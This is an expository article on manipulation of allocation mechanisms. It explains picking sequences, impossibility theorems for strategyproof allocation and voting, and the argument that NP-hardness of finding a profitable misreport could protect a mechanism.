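# Can computational hardness protect allocation mechanisms from manipulation?

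## What is a manipulation of an allocation mechanism, and what makes one hard to find?

An allocation mechanism is a rule that takes the reported preferences of agents, such as people, households or sports teams, and determines who receives which items. The items here are indivisible, such as places on a course, shifts or players. Many such mechanisms can be manipulated, meaning that an agent can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting her preferences. Economists and computer scientists have looked for mechanisms that can't be manipulated, and have found that these tend to lack something else people want. A different proposal, which came out of voting theory in the late 1980s, is to accept a mechanism that can be manipulated as long as finding a beneficial false report would take too much computation.

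### Sequential allocation

Sequential allocation shows all this most simply. Agents take turns in a fixed order, called the picking sequence, and each takes her favourite remaining item. Two captains choosing football teams in a playground use this mechanism. With three agents and six items, the sequence might be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, known as round-robin, or 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, which reverses the order in the second round to offset the advantage of going first. Flammini and Gilbert (2019), in *Parameterized Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, mention its use in the annual draft of the National Basketball Association and in allocating courses at Harvard Business School. According to *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* (2025), the procedure is appealing partly because it is intuitive and easy to run, and because agents reveal only their picks, not what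 every item is worth to them.

The agents can pick items in person, or each can submit a ranking of all the items to a central office that simulates the picking. The theory mostly uses the second version because it reduces each agent's strategy to a single ranking. A report is false if it differs from the agent's true ranking. In the playground version, a false report amounts to passing over the player one wants most.

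A ranking of single items does not determine how an agent compares bundles. Someone who ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d might prefer a and d together to b and c together, or the reverse. The usual assumption is that utility is additive, meaning that each item has a positive value to the agent and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. This leaves out items that are worth more together, like a left and a right shoe. The central office sees only the rankings, not these values.

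### A false report that pays

The standard example comes from *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues, 2016), with values added by Flammini and Gilbert. Three agents divide four items, and the picking sequence is 1, 2, 3, 1. Agents 1 and 3 both rank the items a, b, c, d, and agent 2 ranks them c, d, a, b. Agent 1 values a at 5, b at 4, c at 3 and d at 1.

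Suppose everyone is honest. Agent 1 takes a and agent 2 takes c. Agent 3 wants a, but it is gone, so agent 3 takes b. That leaves d for agent 1, whose bundle {a, d} is worth 6.

Now suppose agent 1 reports c, b, a, d instead. She receives c on the first turn. Agent 2 wanted c but takes d, and agent 3 takes a. Agent 1 then receives b as well, and {b, c} is worth 7.

Since only one item is left when her second turn comes, agent 1's first pick decides everything, and it is easy to list what each first pick would bring her:

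| Agent 1 picks first | Agent 2 takes | Agent 3 takes | Left for agent 1 | Value of her bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | d | 6 |
| b | c | a | d | 5 |
| c | d | a | b | 7 |
| d | c | a | b | 5 |

Whatever she reports, she cannot get the bundles she values most, {a, b} at 9 and {a, c} at 8, and the highest value she can get is 7.

The false report works because it changes what agents 2 and 3 take. When agent 1 takes c, agent 2 takes d instead, which agent 1 hardly values. Because a is still available, agent 3 takes it rather than b. Agent 1 loses a, her favourite item, but gets b and c, her second and third choices.

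*Equilibria of Round-Robin* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which agents A and B divide three items by picking in the order A, B, A. A values x, y and z at 3, 2 and 1, while B values them at 1, 3 and 2. If A picks honestly, she takes x, B takes y, and A ends up with x and z, worth 4. If she takes y first, B takes z and A still gets x, for a total of 5. A can leave x until last because B values it least, a tactic familiar from drafts.

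### Manipulation, best response, strategyproofness

A manipulation is a false report that gives an agent an outcome she truly prefers to the one she would get by reporting honestly. Let $u$ be agent 1's utility, $t$ her true ranking, and $\phi(r)$ the bundle she receives when she reports the ranking $r$ and the others' reports stay the same. Then $r$ is a manipulation if $u(\phi(r)) > u(\phi(t))$. The inequality is strict, as in the definition of a "strictly profitable manipulation" in *On the Convergence of Iterated Round Robin* (2026), so a lie that leaves her bundle unchanged, or swaps it for another of equal value, does not count. The word also implies no blame. Conitzer and Walsh use it purely as a technical term in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* and concede that some people would not call strategic voting manipulative.

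A best response is the report that gives an agent the highest utility, given everyone else's reports. The rankings alone may not determine whether honesty is a best response. Aziz and colleagues showed this by changing the numbers in the example. With values of 3.1, 3, 2 and 1, agent 1 gains from the false report, since {b, c} is worth 5 and {a, d} only 4.1. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both bundles are worth 5, so the honest and false reports are both best responses and there is no manipulation. If she valued a at 10 and the rest at 4, 3 and 1, the lie would lower her utility by 4. The rankings are the same in every case. A manipulator therefore has to know how much she values each item as well as how she ranks them, and she has to know what the others will report.

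A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. One profitable lie in one instance is enough to violate this condition, so the example above shows that sequential allocation is not strategyproof. Manipulation becomes possible when other agents pick between an agent's turns, because her first choice affects what they leave for her second. Under the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, agent 1 takes her two favourite items straight away, so she cannot gain by misreporting.

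In the example, the lie hurts agent 2, who gets her second choice instead of her first, and helps agent 3, who gets a instead of b. Manipulation can also do more general harm. Among its harms in voting, Conitzer and Walsh list the disadvantage to less informed voters and the effort everyone wastes on strategy, even when all of them manipulate equally well. Both largely apply to allocation too. A student who reports her true preferences on the course form can lose a seat to one who has studied last year's demand.

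### Searching for the best lie

Agent 1 could find her best response by brute force, simulating the picking for every possible ranking and keeping the one with the best result. Each simulation is quick, but m items have m! possible rankings (m factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to m). Four items have 24 rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A computer that tested a billion rankings a second would take a few thousandths of a second for ten items and about 77 years for twenty.

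Finding a manipulation is somewhat easier than the number of rankings suggests, because many rankings lead to the same bundle. In the four-item example, the 24 rankings reduce to the four rows of the table. A manipulator could search through bundles instead, which is a much shorter list, but that list also grows exponentially if her number of turns rises in proportion to the number of items.

A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. There are 20! ways to arrange twenty exam scripts, but anyone can alphabetize them in a minute or two without considering most of the arrangements. A similar shortcut may exist for finding the best lie. To argue that a mechanism is safe because manipulating it is hard, one needs grounds for thinking that no shortcut exists, even among algorithms nobody has thought of yet. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems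 by the resources needed to solve them, supplies grounds of roughly that kind.

### P, NP and reductions

The main distinction in complexity theory is whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input size, up to a constant factor. For example, an algorithm that takes m<sup>3</sup> steps on m items takes 8,000 steps for twenty items, and doubling the number of items multiplies the steps by eight. Factorials and exponentials eventually outgrow every fixed power. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists use it as a formal stand-in for "quick to solve".

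NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, a computer can check some piece of evidence for it in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the gap between finding and checking with a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once filled in. The best-response problem takes this yes-or-no form if we ask whether agent 1 has any report that gives her a bundle worth at least some target T, instead of asking for her best report. If T is 7, the ranking c, b, a, d is the evidence, and we can check it by simulating four picks and adding 3 and 4. If T is 8, the answer is no, and no single ranking can show this. Here the table shows it by covering every case, but for large instances nobody knows a general way to prove a "no" with similarly short evidence.

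Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether the two classes are the same, so that whatever is quick to check is also quick to solve. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, illustrates why in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Even with the entire friendship network available, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems, from colouring maps to planning tours, present the same difficulty, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

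Reductions link these problems. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The usual starting point is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", for example "(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s)". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In this example, setting q and r to true makes both clauses true.

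Suppose a procedure turns any 3-SAT formula into a set of agents, items, rankings, values and a target T, so that agent 1 can reach T exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. Anyone with a fast method for finding manipulations could then solve 3-SAT fast by translating the formula and searching for a manipulation that reaches T. The translation must go from the problem already believed to be hard to the problem whose hardness is in question.

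A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. Because every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, a reduction from 3-SAT to a new problem proves that the new problem is NP-hard. Aziz and colleagues found such a reduction for computing best responses in sequential allocation.

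### A statement about the worst case

NP-hardness is a narrower property than the phrase "computationally intractable" suggests. A polynomial-time algorithm must stay within its time limit on every instance, so a problem can be NP-hard because of a few contrived families of instances even when the ones people actually meet are easy. NP-hardness also describes how difficulty grows as instances grow without limit, so no single instance is NP-hard, and the four-item example is easy. If the number of items is fixed at twenty, brute force formally counts as polynomial-time because 20! is a constant, even though the search would take 77 years.

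"NP-hard" also does not mean "needs exponential time", though people often explain it that way. Many researchers had accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which conjectures that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with algorithms whose running times have exponents that grow more slowly than n. Those running times are still far from polynomial, so P versus NP stays open, and 3-SAT is still NP-hard. The speed-up does not automatically extend to other problems in NP because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

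The episode also shows how far theory and practice can differ. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search on any input that fits in the memory of any computer. A mechanism designer should worry about the opposite case, where a problem is hard in theory but easy in practice. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P and NP could differ while existing software still handles the instances people care about well.

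A designer would not need computational hardness if she had a strategyproof mechanism with every other property she wanted. For voting, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s rules this out in most settings, and strategyproof allocation also requires giving up other desirable properties. The question is whether a designer who cannot make honesty the best policy can instead make a beneficial lie too hard to find.

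## Does the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rule out strategyproof allocation?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, concerns voting, in which a group chooses one alternative for everybody. Gibbard (1973) used it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* to confirm a conjecture that no voting system can prevent strategic voting, at least if chance plays no part. The theorem does not apply directly to allocation, and some strategyproof allocation mechanisms are attractive. But later theorems show that strategyproofness in allocation also requires giving up other important properties.

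### The theorem for voting

A voting rule takes every voter's ranking of the alternatives and selects a winner. The theorem covers rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule always selects exactly one winner, without using chance.
- Voters may submit any ranking of the alternatives.
- At least three alternatives can win, each for some combination of ballots.

Every such rule is either dictatorial or manipulable. In a dictatorial rule, one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the alternatives that can win.

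Conitzer and Walsh give an example of a manipulable rule. Three voters choose between a, b and c. The alternative with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three alternatives tie and a, her least preferred alternative, wins. She can get b elected by ranking it first.

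All three conditions matter. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the one you like less can only help it win. Restricting the possible rankings can also help. Suppose the alternatives are tax rates, and every voter has an ideal rate and likes rates less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, choosing the median of the ideal rates is strategyproof. A voter whose ideal rate is above the median can change the result only by naming a rate below the median, which makes the result worse for her.

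Endriss (2011), in *Strategic Manipulation*, sketches a proof of the theorem. Suppose x wins, and some voters then change their ballots without moving x below any alternative they had ranked it above. Under a strategyproof rule, x must still win. Suppose instead that, as the ballots change one at a time, the winner switches from x to y when one voter changes hers. If her new ballot ranks x above y, then a voter who truly holds the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. If her new ballot ranks y above x, then her old one did too, so a voter who truly holds the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. Either way, the rule is manipulable. The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem completes the proof by showing that, with three or more possible winners, only a dictatorship keeps x as the winner in all such cases. The argument assumes that voters can hold any ranking, an assumption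 that fails in allocation.

The theorem guarantees only that some profitable lie exists in some election, though quantitative versions also bound how rare such elections can be.

### Voting rules that use chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the result to rules that turn the ballots into a lottery over the alternatives. A voter's ranking does not determine which lottery she prefers. Of two voters who both rank a first, b second and c third, one with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 would rather have b for certain than a coin flip between a and c, while one with utilities of 3, 1 and 0 would rather have the coin flip. Gibbard therefore counted a rule as strategyproof only if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities consistent with her ranking.

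Some rules pass this test. One draws a ballot at random and elects its top alternative. Another draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. Under the second rule, a false ranking can change the result only to the alternative the voter likes less.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules under which only one voter's ballot counts and rules under which only two alternatives can win. If there are at least three alternatives, and the rule must never elect an alternative that everyone ranks below another, the rule must pick a dictator at random. If the lottery itself must be efficient, meaning that no other lottery gives everyone higher expected utility, the rule must have a single fixed dictator. Gibbard called strategyproof rules of this sort "grossly defective", but Conitzer and Walsh think some of them may be reasonable.

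### Why the theorem does not apply to allocation

To apply the theorem to allocation, we would treat each possible allocation as an alternative. If three agents each receive one of three items, there are six allocations, which a voter could rank in 720 ways without ties. An agent who cares only about her own item cannot have any of these rankings, because she is indifferent between allocations that give her the same item. For example, two allocations give her item a, and they differ only in which of the other agents gets b and which gets c. Her preferences can take only six forms, one for each strict ranking of the three items.

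The theorem does not apply here because the agent cannot avoid the ties, so most of the preferences that the proof relies on never occur. Merely allowing ties would not be enough, since Gibbard notes that the theorem holds whether or not voters may express indifference.

Gibbard also describes a voting rule in which a "dictator" always gets his first choice and, if several alternatives tie for it, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. The henchman rarely has a choice to make in an election, but in allocation the dictator is indifferent between all the allocations that give him his favourite item. The henchman can therefore choose freely from the other items, and a third agent can choose after him. This mechanism is a serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a fixed order. It is strategyproof because an agent's report has no effect before his turn, when he gets his favourite of the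 remaining items. But the first agent always gets his favourite item, so he is still a dictator in the theorem's sense.

### Top trading cycles

When each agent needs only one item, there are also strategyproof mechanisms without a dictator. The best known is top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale. Every agent starts out owning one item and points to the owner of the item she wants most, who may be herself. Moving from each agent to the one she points to eventually leads to a cycle. Each agent in a cycle gets the item she wanted and leaves. The remaining agents then point to the owners of their favourites among the remaining items, and this repeats until everyone has left.

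Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 own items a, b, c and d, respectively. Agent 1 wants item b most, and everyone else wants item a most. Agents 3 and 4 each rank the other's item second. Agents 1 and 2 point at each other, so they swap and leave. Agents 3 and 4 then swap.

Agent 3 cannot get a by lying, because agents 1 and 2 point at each other whatever she reports. In general, any item that an agent prefers to the one she receives left earlier, in a cycle that did not include her. To get it, she would have needed a chain of arrows from its owner to her, and any such chain would have stayed in place until she left. No agent is a dictator, because anyone can miss out on her favourite item if its owner wants to keep it.

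Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, showed that if the agents own the items at the start, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is strategyproof, efficient and individually rational. Individual rationality means that nobody ends up with an item she likes less than her own. Top trading cycles selects the allocation that no group could improve on by trading their own items among themselves.

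### Items without owners

Course places and draft picks have no owners at the start. Svensson proved that when such items are allocated one per agent, a deterministic mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can change what others receive without changing what she receives. It is neutral if swapping two items in everyone's rankings swaps them in the allocation.

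A designer could still hand out the items arbitrarily and then run top trading cycles, but the result would not be neutral. Suppose agent 1 starts with a and agent 2 with b. If both prefer the same item, the agent who started with it keeps it. A neutral mechanism would have to favour the same agent whether both prefer a or both prefer b, so it would treat the agents less evenly.

Non-bossiness is also open to question. A mechanism might let agent 1 choose first and use the rest of her ranking to decide whether agent 2 or agent 3 goes next. She would have no reason of her own to lie, but agent 2 could bribe her. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024) write in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* that the economist William Thomson accepts that non-bossiness is technically convenient but has criticized it in several settings.

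When agents can receive several items, Pápai (2001), in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments*, showed that a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and able to produce every allocation for some set of reports if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship. This is like a serial dictatorship, except that earlier choices can determine who chooses next. Pápai obtained a fixed order by replacing non-bossiness with a stronger condition. Ehlers and Klaus (2003), in *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems*, instead derived sequential dictatorships from efficiency and the requirement that no group can gain by lying together. They obtained a fixed order by also requiring that extra items never make anyone worse off.

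These mechanisms set no limit on how much an agent can take. If the first agent values every item, she takes them all.

### Picking sequences and quotas

Sequential allocation limits each agent to a set number of turns. Bouveret and Lang observe in *Manipulating picking sequences* that a picking sequence is strategyproof only if each agent's turns are consecutive. Otherwise an agent can sometimes gain by leaving its favourite item until later when other agents rank that item low, as in the earlier example with the sequence A, B, A.

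Consecutive turns are unfair when agents want the same things. Suppose two agents both value four items at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 2 gives the first agent items worth 7 and the second agent items worth 3. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 1 gives each agent items worth 5, but it is manipulable.

Giving later agents more turns doesn't solve the problem, because the designer has to fix the number of turns before seeing anyone's preferences. Babaioff and Manaker Morag imagine five agents dividing 1,000 items, and the last agent values only five of them. If the others can take five or more items between them, they may leave her with nothing she values. She is certain to get an item she values only if each of the first four agents takes a single item and she takes the other 996. But that division would be very unfair if everyone valued all the items equally.

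Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that looking beyond picking sequences doesn't help if the mechanism must be deterministic, neutral and non-bossy. They assume that no agent is indifferent between two bundles, and their theorem covers additive utilities that satisfy this condition. Under these conditions, the only strategyproof mechanisms have agents choose in a fixed order, with each taking up to a fixed quota of items in a single turn. The theorem doesn't assume efficiency, as earlier theorems of this type did, and it lets the mechanism leave items unallocated. Asking agents how much they value each item, instead of just how they rank the items, doesn't help either.

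Babaioff and Manaker Morag measure the unfairness with the maximin share. To find an agent's maximin share, imagine that she divides the items into as many bundles as there are agents and then receives the bundle she values least. Her share is the most she can guarantee herself in this way. With n agents and m items, where m is at least n + 2, no strategyproof mechanism that is deterministic, neutral and non-bossy can guarantee everyone a larger fraction of this share than

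$$\frac{1}{\lfloor (m-n+2)/2 \rfloor}.$$

For five agents and 1,000 items, this is 1/498. Algorithms that assume honest reports can guarantee a constant fraction of at least one half.

Another common standard, envy-freeness up to one item, allows an agent to envy someone only if removing a single item from that person's bundle would end the envy. Round-robin meets this standard when everyone is honest. A strategyproof mechanism of the same restricted type can meet it for n agents only if it allocates at most n + 1 items, so with five agents and 1,000 items it would have to leave 994 unallocated.

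Fixed quotas can also be inefficient. In one of Babaioff and Manaker Morag's examples, an agent who values three items at 11, 10 and 10 picks one, and an agent who values them at 10, 1 and 1 gets the other two. Their bundles are worth 11 and 2 to them, but would be worth 20 and 10 if they swapped. This problem disappears if agents compare bundles lexicographically, so that no number of lesser items makes up for losing a better one. Hosseini and Larson (2015) showed in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* that quotas of any size are then efficient among allocations of the same number of items.

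Giving up neutrality may not help much. Amanatidis and colleagues found in 2017 that when two agents must divide all the items between them, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism, neutral or not, guarantees envy-freeness up to one item. Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave the question open for more than two agents when neutrality is not required.

### Choosing the order at random

If each agent needs one item, the designer can make a serial dictatorship fairer by drawing the order at random, with every order equally likely. This mechanism, random priority, is still strategyproof and gives agents with the same preferences the same chances of getting each item. But it can be inefficient, because it may be possible to improve some agents' chances without worsening anyone else's.

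Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, compare it with the probabilistic serial rule, under which agents "eat" probability shares of their favourite remaining items at equal speed. As Manea (2009) recounts, they found a four-agent case in which random priority is worse for everyone than another lottery. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. The two mechanisms give these probabilities:

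| Agents and mechanism | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 1 and 2, probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4, random priority | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| 3 and 4, probabilistic serial | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under random priority, agent 1 has a 1/12 chance of b and agent 3 has a 1/12 chance of a. Both would gain by exchanging these chances before the draw, and the same is true of their chances of c and d. After the draw, no exchange can help one agent without hurting another.

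The probabilistic serial rule avoids this waste but is not strategyproof. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no strategyproof mechanism both treats agents with identical preferences equally and always avoids this waste. In 1990, Lin Zhou had proved the related result that when n agents share n items, no strategyproof mechanism is both symmetric and ex ante efficient. Ex ante efficiency means that no other lottery would raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno, 2024) restates and strengthens Zhou's result.

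Even without equal treatment, the available mechanisms are still close to dictatorship. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) studies strategyproof mechanisms that are efficient whatever utilities lie behind the rankings. It shows that the only ones that also satisfy neutrality, non-bossiness and one further technical condition are hierarchies in which one agent or a pair of agents has control at each stage.

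Lotteries help more when agents receive several items. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) presents a randomized mechanism that guarantees every agent at least a sixth of her maximin share, however the lottery turns out. An agent maximizes her expected utility by reporting honestly, so the mechanism is strategyproof for risk-neutral agents.

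Babaioff and Frosh (2026) proved in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* that no such mechanism can guarantee more than two thirds of the maximin share for two agents, 6/7 for three or 9/10 for any larger number. For two agents, a known mechanism reaches two thirds. Without the honesty requirement, two agents could both get their full shares if one divided the items and the other chose a bundle, and the best possible guarantee approaches the full share as the number of agents grows. The examples behind the 9/10 limit have only n + 5 items for n agents. With so few items, some allocation always gives everyone her full share, so the loss in those examples comes entirely from the need to make honesty optimal.

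These limits apply to the worst case. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) considers whether mechanisms can be strategyproof, fair and efficient in most cases when agents' values are random.

### Preferences on both sides

In some markets both sides have preferences, as when hospitals hire doctors. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their current partners, and nobody would rather be unmatched. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) note that many clearinghouses have adopted deferred acceptance, an algorithm that finds a stable matching and is strategyproof for the proposing side.

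Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides. An example with two doctors and two hospitals shows this. Doctor 1 prefers hospital A and doctor 2 prefers hospital B, but A prefers doctor 2 and B prefers doctor 1. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both doctors their first choice and one that gives both hospitals theirs. If the mechanism selects the doctors' preferred matching, hospital A can claim that it would rather leave the post empty than hire doctor 1. The hospitals' preferred matching is then the only stable one, so A gets doctor 2. If the mechanism selects the hospitals' preferred matching instead, a doctor can manipulate it in the same way.

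Dropping the stability requirement is not enough to make one-to-one matching strategyproof. *An Impossibility Theorem in Matching Problems* (Takagi and Serizawa, 2006) cites a 1994 proof by José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà that a one-to-one matching rule is manipulable if it is efficient and never gives anyone a partner they like less than having none.

### Payments

Charging for items can make honesty optimal without dictators or quotas. Suppose an agent's utility is the value of her bundle minus what she pays. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss her presence causes the others. If three people bid 10, 7 and 4 for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays 7. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, so she has no reason to misstate her value.

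VCG can become impractical with many items because it needs the allocation with the highest welfare, or total value. For most of the kinds of valuation considered by Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, finding that allocation takes communication exponential in the number of items, m. Algorithms that assume honest reports can find allocations with lower welfare using only polynomial communication. They come within a factor of about √m of the highest welfare for general valuations, and within a constant factor for submodular valuations, where an item adds less value the more an agent already has.

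The best known deterministic truthful mechanisms guarantee approximation factors of only about m/log m and √(m/log m) respectively. Both are worse than the ordinary algorithms by a factor of nearly √m, which is 100 for 10,000 items. Better truthful mechanisms may exist, since researchers have proved a gap only in restricted settings. "Truthful" here means that honesty is optimal as long as the other bidders follow the strategies that the mechanism prescribes for some valuation.

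Qiu's new results concern mechanisms that make honesty optimal for each bidder whatever the others do, even if the others react to that bidder's earlier messages. For general valuations, Qiu proved that no deterministic mechanism of this kind with polynomial communication can beat m/log m by more than a constant factor. Randomized mechanisms can do much better for submodular valuations. But payments are not always an option, because schools and sports leagues often don't want to sell places or players to the highest bidder.

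### What a designer has to give up

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own, since a mechanism can ignore the reports and always allocate the items the same way, but it is hard to combine with other properties. For one item per agent, a designer can use top trading cycles if she accepts that initial ownership matters, or random priority if she accepts some waste. For several items without payments, a deterministic, neutral and non-bossy mechanism can be strategyproof only if each agent takes her whole quota in one turn. This rules out alternating turns and, with them, any reasonable guarantee of a fair share. Round-robin is deterministic, neutral and non-bossy, and it is envy-free up to one item when agents are honest, but it gives them an incentive to lie.

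## Why would hardness protect a mechanism that can be manipulated?

The idea of using computational hardness as a defence comes from *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989). They accepted that, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any reasonable voting rule can be manipulated in principle, but argued that a rule might still be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie took too much computation. In their words, a good rule should be "easy to use but hard to abuse", meaning that anyone can compute the winner in polynomial time but finding a manipulation is NP-hard.

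### The manipulator's problem

Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the manipulator knows the voting rule and how everyone else will vote, but has limited computing power. She has to decide whether any ranking she could submit would make a target candidate, x, win. By answering this for each candidate, she finds the best winner she can bring about. In allocation there can be too many bundles to check one by one, so the best-response problem uses a target value instead.

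For many voting rules the manipulator's problem is easy. A greedy algorithm fills in her ballot from the top:

1. Rank x first.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining candidate who could take it without stopping x from winning.
3. If there is one, put that candidate there and go back to step 2 for the place below. If there is none, stop, because no ballot can make x win.

Under the Borda rule with four candidates, for example, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. Ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. Suppose three voters submit the rankings a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; and c, a, d, b. Candidate a then has 7 points, b and c have 5 each, and d has 1. A fourth voter's true ranking is b, a, c, d, but if she submits it, candidate a beats b by 9 points to 8.

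To get b elected, she ranks b first, which brings b to 8 points. The 2 points for second place would take a to 9, so she puts c second instead, which brings c to only 7. If she put a third, a would tie with b and win the tie, so she puts d third and a last. b then wins with 8 points to 7 each for a and c.

The algorithm never goes back to change an earlier choice. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that it doesn't need to if the rule gives every candidate a score, elects the candidate with the highest score, and meets a monotonicity condition. Let $S(P, i)$ be candidate i's score when the manipulator submits ballot P, and let $B(P, i)$ be the set of candidates that P ranks below i. The condition is

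$$B(P', i) \subseteq B(P, i) \;\Rightarrow\; S(P', i) \le S(P, i).$$

Ranking i above more candidates never lowers i's score, so the score depends only on which candidates are below i, not on their order. Once the algorithm places a candidate, that candidate's score is final. If the scores are also quick to compute, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

To see why the algorithm finds a winning ballot whenever one exists, suppose it gets stuck even though some other ballot, P′, would make x win. Let u be the candidate that P′ ranks highest among those the algorithm has not yet placed. If u took the next free place on the greedy ballot, only the other unplaced candidates would be below it. P′ also ranks all of them below u, so u's score would be no higher than under P′. x's score is at least as high as under P′, because x is first on the greedy ballot. Since x beats u under P′, x would still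 beat u with u in that place. The algorithm could therefore have placed u next, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

The algorithm works for plurality, Borda and two rules based on head-to-head majority contests, Copeland and maximin. Copeland scores each candidate by the number of contests they win minus the number they lose, while maximin uses their support in their worst contest. A more complicated formula is not necessarily safer. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that the algorithm would still work for a rule that added a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score.

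### Rules that defeat the greedy algorithm

Chess federations often need to break ties between players. One method, which Bartholdi and colleagues call second-order Copeland, favours the player whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. As a voting rule, it breaks ties under Copeland's rule in the same way.

Second-order scoring violates the monotonicity condition because a candidate's score depends on how well the candidates it beats do against others. The manipulator can change candidate x's score just by reordering the candidates below x, so the algorithm can no longer treat a score as final.

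Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-hard by reducing a version of 3-SAT to it. Every variable p in the formula becomes two candidates, "p" and "not p", and every clause becomes one candidate. The other voters' ballots leave "p" and "not p" tied in their head-to-head contest, so the manipulator's ballot decides it. Every other contest has a margin of two votes, which one ballot cannot overturn. The target x and the clause candidates tie for first place on Copeland score, so the second-order scores decide the election.

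The candidate for the clause "p or q or not r" has beaten the candidates "p", "q" and "not r". It is three points behind x and gains a point for each of these three that wins its undecided contest, so it catches up with x only if all three win. If we count a candidate that loses its undecided contest as true, x stays ahead of every clause candidate exactly when every clause contains at least one true term. A ballot that elects x therefore gives a solution to the formula, and with n variables the manipulator has 2<sup>n</sup> combinations to choose from.

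In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that a much better-known rule, the single transferable vote, is NP-hard to manipulate even if there is only one seat to fill. This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choices. One ballot can change who is eliminated early, which can affect all the later rounds. According to Conitzer and Walsh, researchers have since proved the same for several other rules, including two that repeatedly eliminate candidates with low Borda scores.

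### From a theorem to a defence

An NP-hardness proof does not by itself show that anyone will report honestly. The argument that hardness protects a mechanism needs four premises:

1. Manipulation does harm.
2. To manipulate, an agent must solve the stated problem, which is to find the report that gets her the outcome she is aiming for, given everyone else's reports.
3. Agents cannot solve this problem when it is NP-hard.
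4. Agents who cannot solve it report honestly.

If all four premises are true, a mechanism that is NP-hard to manipulate can avoid the harm of manipulation without being strategyproof. The theorems establish only that manipulation is NP-hard. The premises also depend on how people behave, what they know and which instances they face.

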